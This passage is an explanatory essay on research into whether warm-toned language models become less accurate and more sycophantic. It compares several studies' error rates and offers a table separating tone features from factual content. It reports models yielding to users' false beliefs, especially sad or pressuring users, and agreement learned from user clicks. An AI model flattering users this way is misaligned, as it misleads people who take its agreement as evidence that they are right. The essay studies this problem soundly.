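A user who asks only for a friendlier tone may also get different facts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

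The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than those of the original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on the conversations did not by itself cause the increase in errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

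If this finding holds generally, giving Ana a warm assistant and Carla a plain one would also give Ana less accurate answers, especially when she was upset.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations with the tone left alone, made warm throughout, or adapted to the subject. Averaging their results on the same four kinds of question gives these changes in score, in percentage points:

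| Model | Tone left alone | Warm throughout | Tone adapted to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.3 | −6.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.8 | +3.8 | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −13.3 | −6.8 | −5.0 |

Warm replies did no more damage than the original ones, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the models deteriorated because the conversations differed from the test questions. However, Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm rewrites with cold rewrites, while Shi and colleagues compared them with the original replies, which came from older versions of ChatGPT and may have been worse in other ways.

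The second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to both sides. They built a smaller training set that matched the tests more closely, and warm training then reduced general accuracy only a little. But on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, it lowered scores by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Versions of all three models trained to vary their tone with the subject (direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, warm for emotional support) scored higher on that test than the warm versions. Constant warmth therefore seems to carry a risk, although the replies in the two training sets may have differed in content as well as tone.

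Telling a model to put accuracy first can cause the opposite problem. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy and acknowledgement of feelings separately. Under sustained pressure from a simulated user, the eight models tested either gave way or, when told to prioritise accuracy, became cold and dismissive. A good reply can avoid both failures. If a user says that friends humiliated them for believing the earth is flat, the reply can sympathise about the humiliation and still say that the earth is round.

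### What should follow the user and what should follow the facts

The same division works for the other tone features:

| Feature | Can follow the user's taste | Should follow the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Greetings, sympathy, jokes, use of the user's name | Whether the user is right |
| Apology | Whether to say sorry, and at what length | Whether there was a mistake, and its correction |
| Hedging | How to word the doubt and where to put it | Whether there is doubt, and how much |
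| Praise | How often to mention real strengths | Whether the work has those strengths |

Hedging should vary less with the user's taste than other tone features. In the earlier example of 100 spreadsheet questions, a user who dislikes hedges would lose 8 of their 72 points if the assistant deleted them, and couldn't tell which answers had become less safe. If Carla finds "I think it should probably" irritating, the assistant can write "Column D, but check it" when there is doubt and "Column D" when there is none.

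An assistant can reasonably give a pep talk or a one-sided argument to someone who asks for one, since that person knows what they are getting. But someone whose clicks have taught the assistant to agree has not made that choice, and may take the agreement as evidence of being right. The objection that adults should be free to choose an assistant that always agrees with them therefore doesn't apply to agreement learned from clicks.

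Style is hard to separate from substance in training. Shen and colleagues compared two training objectives for their adapters and found that the one they adopted unintentionally increased hedging in impersonal replies. A developer who offers several tones could check for such side effects by asking every version the same questions, including some from users who are sad or mistaken, and comparing error rates and how often hedged answers are wrong.
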